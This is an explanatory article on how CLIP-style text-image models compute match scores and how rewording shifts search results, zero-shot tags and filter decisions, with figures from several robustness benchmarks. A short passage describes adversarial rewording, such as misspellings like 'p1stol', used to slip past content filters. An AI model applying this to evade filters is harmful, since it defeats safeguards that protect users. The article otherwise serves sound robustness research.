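# How rewording affects text-image retrieval and content classifiers

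## How does a computer match words to pictures?

Image search, automatic photo tagging and many content filters use a program that takes a text and a picture and computes one number for how well they match. Rewording the text can change that number, whether someone swaps a word, restructures the sentence, switches languages, uses slang or a regional word, or picks odd wording to get past a filter. This can change which pictures a search returns, which tag a photo gets or what a filter blocks. How much the number changes depends on how the system computes it.

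Most systems that match words to pictures are based on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). The name CLIP now also refers to the many later models that share its design.

### Two encoders and one space

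CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, which work separately until the final step. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers.

The software puts the text in lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152. A transformer, the kind of network also used in chatbots, then mixes information among the tokens. The network's state at the marker that ends the text represents the whole text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual method for images, which is to cut the picture into square patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels, turn each patch into a vector, and use a transformer to relate the patches to one another. A last step for both text and images maps the result into a shared space, the joint embedding, and scales it to length one.

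The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. If the image vector u and the text vector v both have length one, the score is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, written u · v. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a smaller angle. If training has gone well, a text's vector lies near the vectors of the images it describes.

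Keeping the encoders separate means that each search takes little computation. A service can compute the vectors of its gallery, the set of images it searches, before anyone types a query. Each query then needs one pass through the text encoder and many quick multiplications. *Robota-Embed* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a retrieval system for robots, took about 37 milliseconds on one graphics processor to find the ten best matches among 15 million stored entries. The alternative is a network that takes the query and one candidate together and estimates whether they match, like the second model released with *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It gives finer judgements but must run again for every pair, so it suits a short list of candidates better than a whole gallery.

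In the method that needs less computation, a wording affects the score only through a single vector. If two wordings have text vectors v and v′, their scores on an image u differ by u · (v − v′), which is at most √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine similarity between the two texts. Two wordings with a similarity of 0.99 could therefore differ by up to 0.14 on some image. The difference should be well below this maximum for ordinary pictures, but much smaller differences are enough to change a result, as the table of scores further down illustrates.

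### What the training rewards

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words that accompany each image. It learned slowly, which they attributed to the wide variety of texts that people attach to pictures. So they gave the model the easier task of choosing which text, as a whole, belongs with the image. On a simple baseline, this change made learning about four times as efficient.

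The objective that does this is the contrastive loss. Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. The program computes the score sᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ of every image i with every text j, which gives N true pairings and N² − N mismatched ones. Then it computes

L₁ = −(1/N) Σᵢ log ( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

L₂ = −(1/N) Σᵢ log ( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) )

L = (L₁ + L₂) / 2

and adjusts both encoders to make L smaller. L₁ takes each image in turn and turns its scores with all N texts into probabilities. It is small when the image's own text gets nearly all of the probability. L₂ does the same for each text across the N images. The loss therefore rewards a true pair for scoring higher than its rivals in the batch.

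The temperature, τ, controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the probabilities, and the model learns it along with its other parameters. At CLIP's starting value of 0.07, a text whose cosine is 0.07 higher than that of a single rival gets about 73 per cent of the probability. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100, where the same lead gives odds of roughly 1,100 to 1, so a difference in cosine that looks negligible to a person can have a large effect on the loss.

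L depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score in the batch doesn't change it. A pair's contribution to L also depends on which other pairs are in the batch, as Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Perception Encoder*, which describes a recent Meta model that uses CLIP's loss. When they doubled the batch from about 32,000 pairs to 64,000, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, rose by 0.6 points. They attribute the gain to the greater chance of near misses (wrong pairings that almost match) in a larger batch, although the change also doubled the number of training examples.

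CLIP's loss counts every text from another pair as wrong, even if it fits the picture. If one batch holds two beach photos with the captions "a kid on the beach" and "a child by the sea", training pushes each caption away from the other photo. Some newer training recipes guard against this. For example, *WeMM-Embedding* (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) drops near-duplicates from the list of wrong answers. In a small trial, leaving that step out lowered the average score on a 78-task benchmark slightly, from 71.9 to 71.4. CLIP's loss also never compares one text with another, so training brings two wordings of the same meaning closer together only indirectly, through the pictures they accompany.

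### One score, three uses

Here are invented scores for four texts and four pictures.

| Text | A: girl eating pizza | B: boy on a bicycle | C: dog on a sofa | D: bicycle rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kid" | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| "child" | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| "dog" | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| "bicycle" | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

A search sorts the gallery by the scores in one row, so the query "kid" brings up picture A first and "child" brings up picture B first.

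A tagger uses one column, which holds a single picture's scores against a list of category names. Each name usually sits inside a short template such as "A photo of a dog.", and the tagger keeps the name with the highest score. With the names "kid", "dog" and "bicycle", picture B is tagged "bicycle", which scores 0.25 against 0.24 for the next-highest name. If "child" replaces "kid", the same picture is tagged "child". This method is called zero-shot tagging because the system needs no labelled examples of the categories. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with it.

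A filter can use the score in a single cell. Someone sets a threshold, here 0.26, and the system tags or blocks any picture that scores above it. Only picture A scores above the threshold when the reference text is "kid", and only picture B does when it is "child".

The scores for "kid" and "child" differ by at most 0.03 on any picture, yet all three outcomes changed. The same change in scores can affect search, tagging and filtering differently. If "child" had scored exactly 0.03 lower than "kid" on every picture, the search results would be identical. The tagger would change its answer only where another category scored almost as high, while the filter would miss every picture that had exceeded its threshold by 0.03 or less.

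The contrastive loss also helps least with thresholds, because it trains the order of scores but does not fix their general level. Some later models address this. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that classifies each image-text pairing separately as a match or a mismatch, which ties the scores to a fixed boundary. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) keeps the contrastive loss and adds penalties on the scores of true pairs and near misses, specifically for tasks that depend on a threshold. These changes should make one threshold more meaningful across queries, but they do not guarantee that two wordings of a query will fall on the same side of it.

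### When do two texts mean the same?

Rewording takes several forms. A synonym replaces one word without changing the scene described. A full paraphrase may change most of the words and their order, so that "a kid holding a pizza box" becomes "a box of pizza in the hands of a small child". A typing error such as "chidl" misspells the intended word, which changes how the software splits the text into tokens. A translation puts the whole text into another language. A dialect word, such as "bairn" for a child in Scotland and the north of England, is used by only some speakers of a language. Slang is similar, but varies more by age group or social circle than by region.

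Adversarial rewording differs from the other kinds in its purpose, which is to make the model fail while people still understand the intended meaning. It can use any of the other methods, including misspellings such as "p1stol", foreign words and roundabout descriptions. Ordinary rewordings show how a system usually behaves, while adversarial ones come closer to showing how badly it can behave, so results for one are a poor guide to results for the other.

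All of this assumes that the two texts mean the same thing, which is a matter of degree. "Kid" and "child" are almost a clear case. In *Adapting Dual-encoder Vision-language Models for Paraphrased Retrieval*, Cheng, Shin and colleagues (2024) start with the query "A young kid is holding a box of pizza" and change "kid" to "child". It is hard to imagine a photo that fits one version and not the other. But whether two words are synonyms depends on the sentence, since elsewhere a kid can be a young goat and somebody's child can be fifty years old.

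Polysemy, when one word has several meanings, causes problems if a system is given only the word without context. Radford and colleagues found that ImageNet has one category for cranes that lift loads and another for cranes that fly. In a set of pet photos, "boxer" means a breed of dog, but the word alone could also mean an athlete.

Some rewordings change which pictures fit a caption. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite captions and asked native English speakers to grade each pair from 0 to 5 for sameness of meaning. A slice of pizza on a napkin, reworded as a piece of pizza on a paper towel, got a 4. The change from "slice" to "piece" may explain part of the lost point, but the change from "napkin" to "paper towel" is the more likely reason. A napkin can be made of linen, and a photo of pizza on folded linen fits only the first caption. A search engine that returns somewhat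 different pictures for these two queries may therefore be working correctly.

Further down the scale, a cat "laying down" on a keyboard and a cat "stretched out" on one got a 3. A person skating on pieces of wood and a person skating on an ice rink got a 1 because the language model had changed the scene. Cheng and colleagues kept only pairs with a 5 for their test. Even these are slightly debatable, as one of them changes "smiling" to "grinning". A change in results is therefore evidence against a model only to the extent that the two texts were equivalent, so it matters a good deal who checked their equivalence.

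### Which models do this work in 2026?

SigLIP 2, from Google DeepMind, and Perception Encoder still use CLIP's layout, with one encoder for text and one for images. SigLIP 2 also broadens the range of languages, with a vocabulary of 256,000 word pieces and training texts in 109 languages, although nine in ten training pairs come from English web pages. It takes at most 64 tokens of text, fewer than CLIP's 76.

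The newer embedders start from a multimodal language model, a network that has already learned to handle text and pictures together. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding appeared in January 2026, and *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented Google's embedder in May. Tencent's WeMM-Embedding, which runs in WeChat's search, followed in August, and Google's small EmbeddingGemma 2 in October. These models turn both text and images into tokens and process them in one shared network. Qwen3-VL-Embedding and WeMM-Embedding use the network's state at an added final token as the vector, while the two Google models average over all tokens. As in earlier models, cosine similarity gives the score, much of the training uses a contrastive loss, and the score has the same three uses.

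The text side, by contrast, has changed a great deal. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP's text encoder, which has 63 million parameters in its base size, from scratch on only the texts paired with images. The newer models start from a language model already trained on far more text. Several also train on pairs of texts. Schechter Vera and colleagues, for instance, begin with a text-only stage whose tasks include sentence similarity, so their model learns to compare wordings directly, whereas CLIP's loss does not compare texts with each other. Input can also be much longer, up to 32,768 tokens for Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which supports more than 30 languages. That model also takes a written instruction with each input, by default a request to represent the input, and the wording of that instruction can vary too.

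All this gives reason to expect steadier behaviour under rewording, but most published measurements concern CLIP models from 2021 to 2023. The usual benchmarks report recall at k, the share of queries whose correct image is among the first k results. On COCO, a collection of everyday photos with human captions, Tschannen and colleagues list a recall at 1 of 36.5 per cent for a large CLIP model and 56.1 for their own best. Gemini Embedding 2 reaches 62.9 and the largest WeMM-Embedding 64.6, according to their developers. Architecture does not explain all of these differences, since DFN, a CLIP-style model, gets 63.1 with the help of a data filter tuned on COCO itself. These scores measure how often one wording finds its picture, so they could rise even if a second wording of the same query still brought up other images.

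## How much do search results change when a query is reworded?

Rewording a query without changing its meaning replaces roughly three of CLIP's top ten images in a gallery of 5,000, and four in a gallery of 128,000. The study behind these figures directly compared the results for the original and reworded queries, and had people grade the paraphrases. Most other tests of rewording measure recall instead.

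### Comparing two lists of results

Suppose a search returns pictures A, B, C and D, in that order, and a reworded query returns B, A, C and E. The Jaccard similarity at k is the number of pictures in the top k of both lists, divided by the number in the top k of at least one. Here three pictures are in both lists and five are in at least one, so the Jaccard similarity at 4 is 3/5, or 0.6.

Jaccard similarity ignores order within the first k places. Average overlap at k takes order into account by repeating the comparison at every depth from 1 to k. If Q(d) is the set of the first d results for the original query and P(d) is the same for the paraphrase, then

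AO@k = (1/k) Σ |Q(d) ∩ P(d)| / d, summed over d = 1, 2, …, k

where |Q(d) ∩ P(d)| is the number of pictures that the two shortened lists share. In the example, the lists share nothing at depth 1, since one starts with A and the other with B. At depth 2 they share both pictures, at depth 3 all three, and at depth 4 three out of four. The average overlap at 4 is therefore (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.6875.

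A shared picture adds to this sum at every depth from the point where both lists include it, so agreement near the top counts most. With k = 10, a picture that comes first in both lists contributes 0.29 to a maximum score of 1, while one that comes tenth in either list contributes 0.01 at most. If rewording only swaps the first two pictures, Jaccard similarity at 10 stays at 1, but average overlap at 10 drops to 0.9. This weighting suits image search because people look at the first results most.

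Recall at k, by contrast, depends on only one picture per query, the one that the caption was written for. If that picture comes third in both lists and the other nine pictures all differ, both searches count as successes under recall at 10, although the Jaccard similarity is only 1/19, about 0.05. Averaging over many queries can hide further changes. If a rewording pushes the correct picture out of the first ten for 50 queries and brings it in for another 50, recall at 10 is unchanged.

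Overlap does not measure the quality of results, so a program that returned the same ten pictures for every query would get a perfect score. It also counts a swap between two equally suitable photos of a dog on a sofa as a change, even though most users wouldn't mind. Overlap is most useful alongside recall, for comparing models that find the right picture about equally often.

### A benchmark of paraphrases

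Cheng and colleagues built their benchmark from 5,000 captions of COCO photos. They asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to paraphrase each caption five times, using as many synonyms as possible. In the grading described in the previous section, 4,155 captions had at least one paraphrase that received the top grade, and the researchers picked one of these paraphrases at random for each. In a typical pair, "A man kneeling down in front of a refrigerator" becomes "A man on his knees in front of a fridge".

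They searched two galleries with these pairs. One held the 5,000 photos in COCO's validation set, and the other held those photos plus 123,000 others from COCO. They tested two models in a small standard size, the original CLIP and OpenCLIP, which is a reproduction of CLIP trained on public data. They also trained a model with CLIP's design on only 12 million image-text pairs, as a baseline for experiments with other training methods. All figures in the table are percentages.

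| Model | Recall at 5 on COCO | Average overlap at 10, small gallery | Jaccard at 10, small gallery | Average overlap at 10, large gallery | Jaccard at 10, large gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 400 million pairs | 56.0 | 67.0 | 58.1 | 52.8 | 42.6 |
| OpenCLIP, about 413 million pairs | 60.9 | 68.1 | 59.5 | 51.5 | 42.5 |
| CLIP's design, 12 million pairs | 35.8 | 50.9 | 42.5 | 33.8 | 26.4 |

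A Jaccard score is easier to picture as a number of shared images. Two lists of ten with s images in common contain 20 − s distinct images between them, so J = s/(20 − s) and s = 20J/(1 + J). CLIP's 58.1 per cent corresponds to about 7 shared images out of 10, and its 42.6 per cent to about 6. The true averages may be slightly lower, because converting an average Jaccard score overstates the count when scores vary a lot between queries. Two random lists of ten from the small gallery would share an image in about one of every fifty comparisons, so CLIP's results for the two wordings are clearly related, though still noticeably different.

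The top few results seem to be no more stable than the rest. Average overlap is the mean of the shares of results in common at depths 1 to 10, and for CLIP it is close to, or slightly below, the share at depth 10. It would be higher if the top results were much more stable than those below them.

The texts and their vectors are identical in both tests, so the drop between the two galleries comes from the number of competing pictures. The larger gallery has more pictures with nearly equal scores. Commercial photo libraries hold far more than 128,000 pictures, so their results could be even less stable, but two gallery sizes are too few to predict by how much.

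OpenCLIP's recall at 5 is almost five points higher than CLIP's, but its overlap is about the same, slightly better in the small gallery and slightly worse in the large one. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern with the 12-million-pair model. When they started its image encoder from a network already trained on ImageNet, recall at 5 rose from 35.8 to 42.0 per cent, but average overlap in the large gallery rose only from 33.8 to 35.5. A better image encoder helps the model find the right picture but has little effect on how far apart the text encoder places two wordings.

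The amount of training data may matter more. Both models trained on about 400 million pairs have much higher overlap than the one trained on 12 million, but the training runs also differed in other ways.

The benchmark may overstate the effect of everyday rewording, because GPT-3 was told to change as many words as it could, whereas a person who retries a search may change only one. Some paraphrases also correct errors in the original, as when "some planes on an air port run way" becomes "Some aircraft are positioned on a runway at an airport". Small changes can still have large effects. When Cheng and colleagues changed "kid" to "child" in the pizza query, only one of the top pictures they show appeared for both wordings. They chose that example to illustrate the problem, so the averages are a better guide to what usually happens.

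### Synonyms, translations and typing errors

The paraphrase benchmark gives one figure for many kinds of change. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of different kinds of change separately in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*. They altered COCO captions in 16 ways, from typing errors to changes of style, and called the result COCO-TP. They applied each change of letters or words at five strengths and averaged the results, but applied changes to whole sentences at only one strength.

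Their main measure is the sum of six recall figures, at 1, 5 and 10 for finding a picture from its caption and at 1, 5 and 10 for finding a caption from its picture, so the maximum is 600. When Cheng and colleagues later ran the small CLIP model on COCO-TP, its total fell from 361.8 with the original captions to an average of 308.1 with the altered ones, a loss of 14.8 per cent. The loss varied greatly with the type of change, as this selection shows. The examples are versions of "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples."

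| Change | Example | Loss in CLIP's total |
|---|---|---|
| Active voice | "There are apples in an orange metal bowl strainer." | 0.6% |
| Translation into German and back | "Apples are placed in an orange metal bowl strainer." | 3.0% |
| Passive voice | "Some apples are in an orange metal bowl strainer." | 3.6% |
| Two words swapped | "An orange metal strainer bowl filled with apples." | 11.8% |
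| Synonyms | "An orange alloy bowl strainer filled with apples." | 13.4% |
| Text-scanning errors | "An 0range metal bowl strainer filled with app1es." | 18.6% |
| Keyboard errors | "An orange metal bowk strainer filled witj apples." | 35.1% |

On average, the five changes to whole sentences lowered CLIP's total by about 2 per cent, the five changes to words by about 9 per cent, and the six kinds of spelling error by about 30 per cent. OpenCLIP's losses were almost the same, at 2.7 per cent for back-translation, 13.2 for synonyms and 34.6 for keyboard errors. These models seem to handle a new sentence structure well if the important words remain, but they do worse with an unusual word and worst with a misspelled one.

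The low figure for back-translation is consistent with the paraphrase benchmark. Translating a simple caption into German and back often changes only a word or two, whereas GPT-3 was instructed to change many. The measures also differ, and a search can still find the correct picture when several of the other results have changed.

The combined total also doesn't show how much a searcher may notice, because it mixes the two directions of search and three values of k. Qiu and colleagues list these results separately for their own run of CLIP, whose total of 394.5 with the original captions suggests a larger version of the model. Putting captions in the active voice barely changed that total, and the model ranked the correct picture first for 36.1 per cent of them. With synonyms, that figure was 29.2 per cent, about a fifth lower. Recall at 10 fell by only about a tenth, from 70.9 to 63.6 per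 cent, so rewording often lowers the correct picture's rank but leaves it in the first ten.

Their figures for each kind of spelling error are less reliable. In their results for CLIP on COCO, all six kinds of error give almost the same total, between 285.4 and 286.4. On Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photos, the six totals range from 431.8 to 478.2. The other models they tested on COCO also show clear differences between the kinds of error. They may have used the same set of altered captions for all six tests of CLIP on COCO. The table uses Cheng and colleagues' figures because their run shows the expected differences.

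To check that the altered captions kept their meaning, Qiu and colleagues used a language model to compare each one with the original. If the two were not similar enough, the software altered the caption again, up to 100 times, and discarded it if no attempt passed. Ten volunteers also judged 5,000 image-text pairs each, some with altered text and some with an altered picture, and found that 99 per cent still matched.

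That is a weaker test than asking whether two texts mean the same. The example of a casual style, "An orange metal bowl is filled with apples", no longer mentions the strainer, so it fits photos of ordinary bowls as well as the original photo. Synonyms have a similar problem because the software picks them at random. "Alloy" is narrower than "metal", and few people would use it to describe a kitchen bowl. Some of the 13.4 per cent loss is therefore a reasonable response to a changed description. This objection hardly applies to typos such as "witj", which any reader would take for "with".

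In Qiu and colleagues' tests on COCO, CLIP lost 13.4 per cent on average, ALBEF 7.7 per cent and BLIP 6.6 per cent. Unlike CLIP, ALBEF and BLIP have an additional network that processes the text and the picture together, like the reranking model in the previous section. Both had also been trained further for this task, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap, because further training reduced CLIP's loss only to 11.9 per cent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that BLIP benefits from having learned to generate text as well as match it. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the models also differ in training data and size.

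### Do other models react in the same way?

CLIP may be unusually sensitive to rewording for a model with two separate encoders. In *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval*, Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared it with three others. ALIGN is a Google model trained on more than a billion image-text pairs that had not been carefully cleaned. AltCLIP replaces CLIP's text encoder with one already trained on text in many languages. GroupViT learns to divide a picture into meaningful regions. None of the four received extra training for the test.

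The researchers altered captions from COCO and Flickr30k by replacing words with synonyms, adding typing errors, shuffling the words or adding a statement that is always true and so gives no information. For image search alone, they added recall at 1, 5 and 10 to get a total out of 300. The table shows how much of that total each model lost.

| Model | Synonyms, COCO | Synonyms, Flickr30k | Typing errors, COCO | Typing errors, Flickr30k | All words shuffled, Flickr30k |
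|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 6.2% | 2.6% | 11.2% | 5.6% | 25.7% |
| AltCLIP | 6.7% | 4.2% | 12.4% | 9.0% | 21.6% |
| CLIP | 18.8% | 6.5% | 27.4% | 18.7% | 36.1% |
| GroupViT | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.3% | 11.2% | 10.8% |

Typing errors lowered all four models' scores more than synonyms did, in line with COCO-TP. ALIGN and AltCLIP lost at most about half as much as CLIP from typing errors, so CLIP's figures don't apply to every model of its type. GroupViT's results are harder to interpret because it was much worse at the task even with unaltered captions. Its total on Flickr30k with those captions was 53.6, compared with 108.3 for CLIP and 162.0 for ALIGN.

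CLIP's results on COCO may be unreliable. Shuffling every word reduced its total from 91.3 to 41.2, but shuffling only the nouns and adjectives reportedly reduced it further, to 31.2. On Flickr30k, shuffling only the nouns and adjectives did less damage than shuffling every word, as one would expect. If something went wrong in CLIP's COCO tests, its 18.8 per cent loss from synonyms could be wrong too. Its 6.5 per cent loss from synonyms on Flickr30k looks more plausible when compared with the other models' results.

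Hendriksen and colleagues conclude that word order matters more than any other factor they tested, contrary to earlier work that found little effect from shuffling. Their result is weak evidence about paraphrases, however, because a shuffled caption is no longer a sentence, and shuffling may obscure which adjective belongs to which noun. Paraphrases also move words around, but they keep those relationships intact. In Cheng and colleagues' run of COCO-TP, putting a caption into the passive voice lowered CLIP's performance by 3.6 per cent, far less than shuffling did in Hendriksen and colleagues' tests.

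More detailed captions gave some protection when Hendriksen and colleagues repeated their tests with fuller versions of the COCO captions. ALIGN's loss from typing errors fell from 11.2 to 8.5 per cent, and AltCLIP's from 12.4 to 10.7. This makes sense, since one damaged word matters less when the others still identify the picture. The benefit was less consistent on Flickr30k, where the original captions are already more detailed. If the COCO result holds more widely, short search queries could be more sensitive to wording than captions of ten words or more.

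Altering a query sometimes improved its results. In one example, misspelling "couple" as "coupel" moved the correct picture up the list. Such gains partly cancel the losses in an average, so recall may fall only slightly even when many searches change.

### The PRSM study

In *PRSM*, Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025) proposed a pair of measures, called the Paraphrase Ranking Stability Metric, to compare the result lists themselves on a larger scale. They tested CLIP on Social Counterfactuals, a dataset of pictures of people whose captions differ in demographic attributes, such as "A photo of a young female academic". Their results cover 170,832 captions.

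PRSM can compare any number of wordings, m, by averaging over all pairs. Its local version is

PRSM_local(k) = 2/(m(m − 1)) Σ |Rₖ(qᵢ) ∩ Rₖ(qⱼ)| / k, summed over all pairs i < j

where Rₖ(q) is the set of the first k pictures for wording q. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the factor in front of the sum turns it into an average. For two wordings, the measure is simply the share of the first k pictures that both lists contain.

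Schlegel and colleagues made three kinds of paraphrase. For the first, they used Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to rewrite whole captions, and checked a sample of 100 by hand. For the second, they changed only the opening words, using "an image of", "a photo of", "a picture of" or nothing. For the third, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for a synonym of each demographic attribute and replaced one or both attributes in the caption with these synonyms.

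| Change to the caption | Overlap in the first 100 | Overlap in the first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "an image of" becomes "a picture of" | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| "an image of" disappears | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Synonym for the second attribute | 73.9% | 81.1% |
| Synonym for the first attribute | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama rewrites the whole caption | 64.2% | 73.3% |
| Synonyms for both attributes | 63.1% | 72.6% |

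Replacing two attributes had slightly more effect than rewriting the whole caption, probably because the attributes carry much of the information in such a short text. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the synonyms may not mean exactly the same as the original, which would account for part of the change. That explanation doesn't apply to removing the opening words "an image of", which don't describe what the image shows, yet removing them still changed about 21 of the first 100 pictures. Schlegel and colleagues regard this as robust, and the results did change less than with the other rewordings, but a person using the search would have no reason to expect any change.

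Schlegel and colleagues also compared captions that mention women with captions that mention men. The differences were small and did not all go the same way. After Llama's first paraphrase, the overlap in the first 100 results was 66.9 per cent for women and 68.8 per cent for men. With synonyms for both attributes, it was 68.4 per cent for women and 64.9 per cent for men. They warn that even small differences could add up in a system that many people use.

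The larger difference may be between captions about women or men and the remaining captions. The overlaps for women and for men are both higher than the overall figure, which was 64.2 per cent for Llama's paraphrases. If the overall figure is an average over all captions, the 25,080 captions in neither group must have an overlap of only about 43 per cent. But the researchers may have searched a smaller gallery for each gender, which would have raised the overlaps for both.

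### A correlation that looks wrong

PRSM also has a global version, which compares the order of the whole gallery:

PRSM_global = 2/(m(m − 1)) Σ ρ(R(qᵢ), R(qⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Here R(q) is the complete list of results, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. To compute ρ for two lists of n pictures, one takes the difference D between each picture's places in the two lists and calculates

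ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation between two orderings is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. Schlegel and colleagues report values between 0.02 and 0.04 throughout, and conclude that CLIP's full rankings are highly unstable even where the top results agree.

These values are hard to believe. Changing "an image of" to "a picture of" kept 92.5 per cent of the first 1,000 pictures, yet the reported correlation for that change is only 0.024. The same two text vectors determine every picture's score. If they are close enough to select nearly the same 1,000 pictures, they should also put most of the others in a similar order, though the order could in principle be stable only at the top. The correlations also don't follow the overlaps. Llama's full rewrites changed far more of the top results than the new opening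 words did, but their correlation is slightly higher, at 0.030.

One possible cause is a programming error that is easy to make. A search program usually returns a list of image identifiers with the best match first. If someone passes two such lists directly to a function for Spearman's correlation, the function treats the identifiers as measurements. It compares the identifiers at the same place in each list, instead of comparing each image's places in the two lists.

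A search might return five images, numbered 1 to 5, in the order 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 for one wording of a query and 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 for another. The two results are very similar because only neighbouring images have changed places.

| Image | Place in the first list | Place in the second list | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

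The squared differences add up to 4, so the correct correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Comparing the identifiers position by position instead gives differences of 4, −4, 2, −2 and 0. Their squares add up to 40, so the result is 1 − 240/120 = −1, as if the order had been completely reversed.

This example was chosen to give an extreme value. In a long list with arbitrary identifiers, even small shifts would pair unrelated identifiers, and the correlation would be close to 0, as in the published results. The error could plausibly explain those results, but this is an inference from the formula and the numbers, and only the code could confirm it. The overlap figures would be correct either way, because counting shared pictures requires only their identifiers. Until someone checks the calculation, the correlations are poor evidence that CLIP's full rankings are unstable.

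### Results for newer models

Although the PRSM study dates from 2025, it tested CLIP, and none of the four studies tested SigLIP 2, Qwen3-VL-Embedding or Gemini Embedding 2.

Cheng and colleagues' benchmark would be a good test of how stable these newer models' results are. The paraphrases and their grades already exist, so the test would only need vectors for 8,310 captions and 128,000 photos. It should also include short captions worded like searches, because the existing pairs are mostly complete descriptions. Without such a test, the figure of six or seven shared pictures out of ten applies only to the small version of CLIP and its close relative OpenCLIP.

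## Does a tag depend on which synonym names the category?

A tag can depend heavily on which synonym names the category. On one set of bird photos, replacing Latin species names with English ones raised an OpenCLIP model's accuracy from 7 to 40 per cent. The effect is much smaller when the names were already carefully chosen. On ImageNet, switching to more common synonyms changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

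### The name is the classifier

A conventional image classifier learns a set of weights for each category from labelled pictures, so renaming "sofa" to "couch" changes only the word that users see. A zero-shot tagger uses the text vector of the category's name in place of those learned weights, so renaming the category also changes the classifier.

If u is the image vector and t_a and t_b are the text vectors for the names of categories a and b, the tagger ranks a above b when u · (t_a − t_b) is positive. Renaming a changes t_a, which moves the boundary between a and every other category. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, one new name moves 999 boundaries. Even pictures unrelated to the renamed category can change tags if the new name scores higher on them than the old one did.

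A tagging service usually computes the category vectors once and reuses them for every picture, so a category name that happens to work badly affects the whole collection, rather than a single search as a query would. The same is true of category names in a content filter.

### Synonyms for actions

Gupta, Vuillecard and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of Vision-Language Models for Improving Gaze Following*, varied category names while working on a system that predicts where people in a picture are looking. They drew a red ellipse around one person and used BLIP-2 to score the picture against texts such as "this person is speaking". They then replaced the word for the action, for example "speaking" with "talking" or "narrating", and "reaching" with "grabbing", "catching" or "picking up". They compared the best, worst and mean result for each action, and report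 that the choice of synonym can change performance "by a large margin".

The measure was average precision, which is high when people performing an action get higher scores for it than people who are not. It depends only on the order of the scores for that action, so the synonyms must have changed the order, not just raised or lowered all the scores together.

However, these words are not exact synonyms. A person can reach for a cup without catching anything, and narrating is a specific kind of speaking.

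### Latin and English species names

A species' scientific and common names are closer to exact synonyms, since "Lepus timidus" and "mountain hare" refer to the same animal. *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of name on four datasets, using a small and a large OpenCLIP model. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

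| Dataset | Latin, small model | English, small model | Latin, large model | English, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-Aves, 200 birds | 7.1 | 39.8 | 11.1 | 59.0 |
| CUB200, 200 birds | 6.1 | 56.0 | 6.9 | 76.3 |
| Semi-iNaturalist, 810 species of all kinds | 6.8 | 13.5 | 9.2 | 20.2 |
| Flowers102, 102 flowers | 66.4 | 61.9 | 77.3 | 73.5 |

Each comparison uses the same pictures, so the differences come from the names. With English names, the large model beat a conventional classifier that had reached 56.6 per cent on Semi-Aves after training on labelled pictures. But it was hardly better than the small model on either set of birds when given Latin names. A more capable model evidently can't make up for a name that its text encoder represents poorly.

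Parashar and colleagues attribute the failure to missing training data. OpenCLIP learned from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, and only 468 of the 810 Latin names in Semi-iNaturalist occur in those captions. But a name's presence in the captions is not enough to ensure high accuracy. Of the 200 Latin bird names in CUB200, 190 occur there, yet accuracy with the Latin names was only 6 per cent. On Flowers102, where 98 of 102 Latin names occur, it was 66 per cent. Gardeners and plant sellers often use botanical names, so these may be much more common online than the Latin names of birds.

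Using whichever name was more frequent in LAION-400M for each species generally gave the best results. On all four datasets, the small model did at least slightly better this way than with only Latin or only English names. It reached 68.4 per cent on Flowers102.

### Is the most common name the best one?

In a follow-up, *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to everyday categories. They asked ChatGPT for synonyms of each category name and counted the captions that contained any of them. They also used a language model, Llama 2, to remove captions that used the word in another sense, such as those mentioning "Tiger Woods" when the category was the animal.

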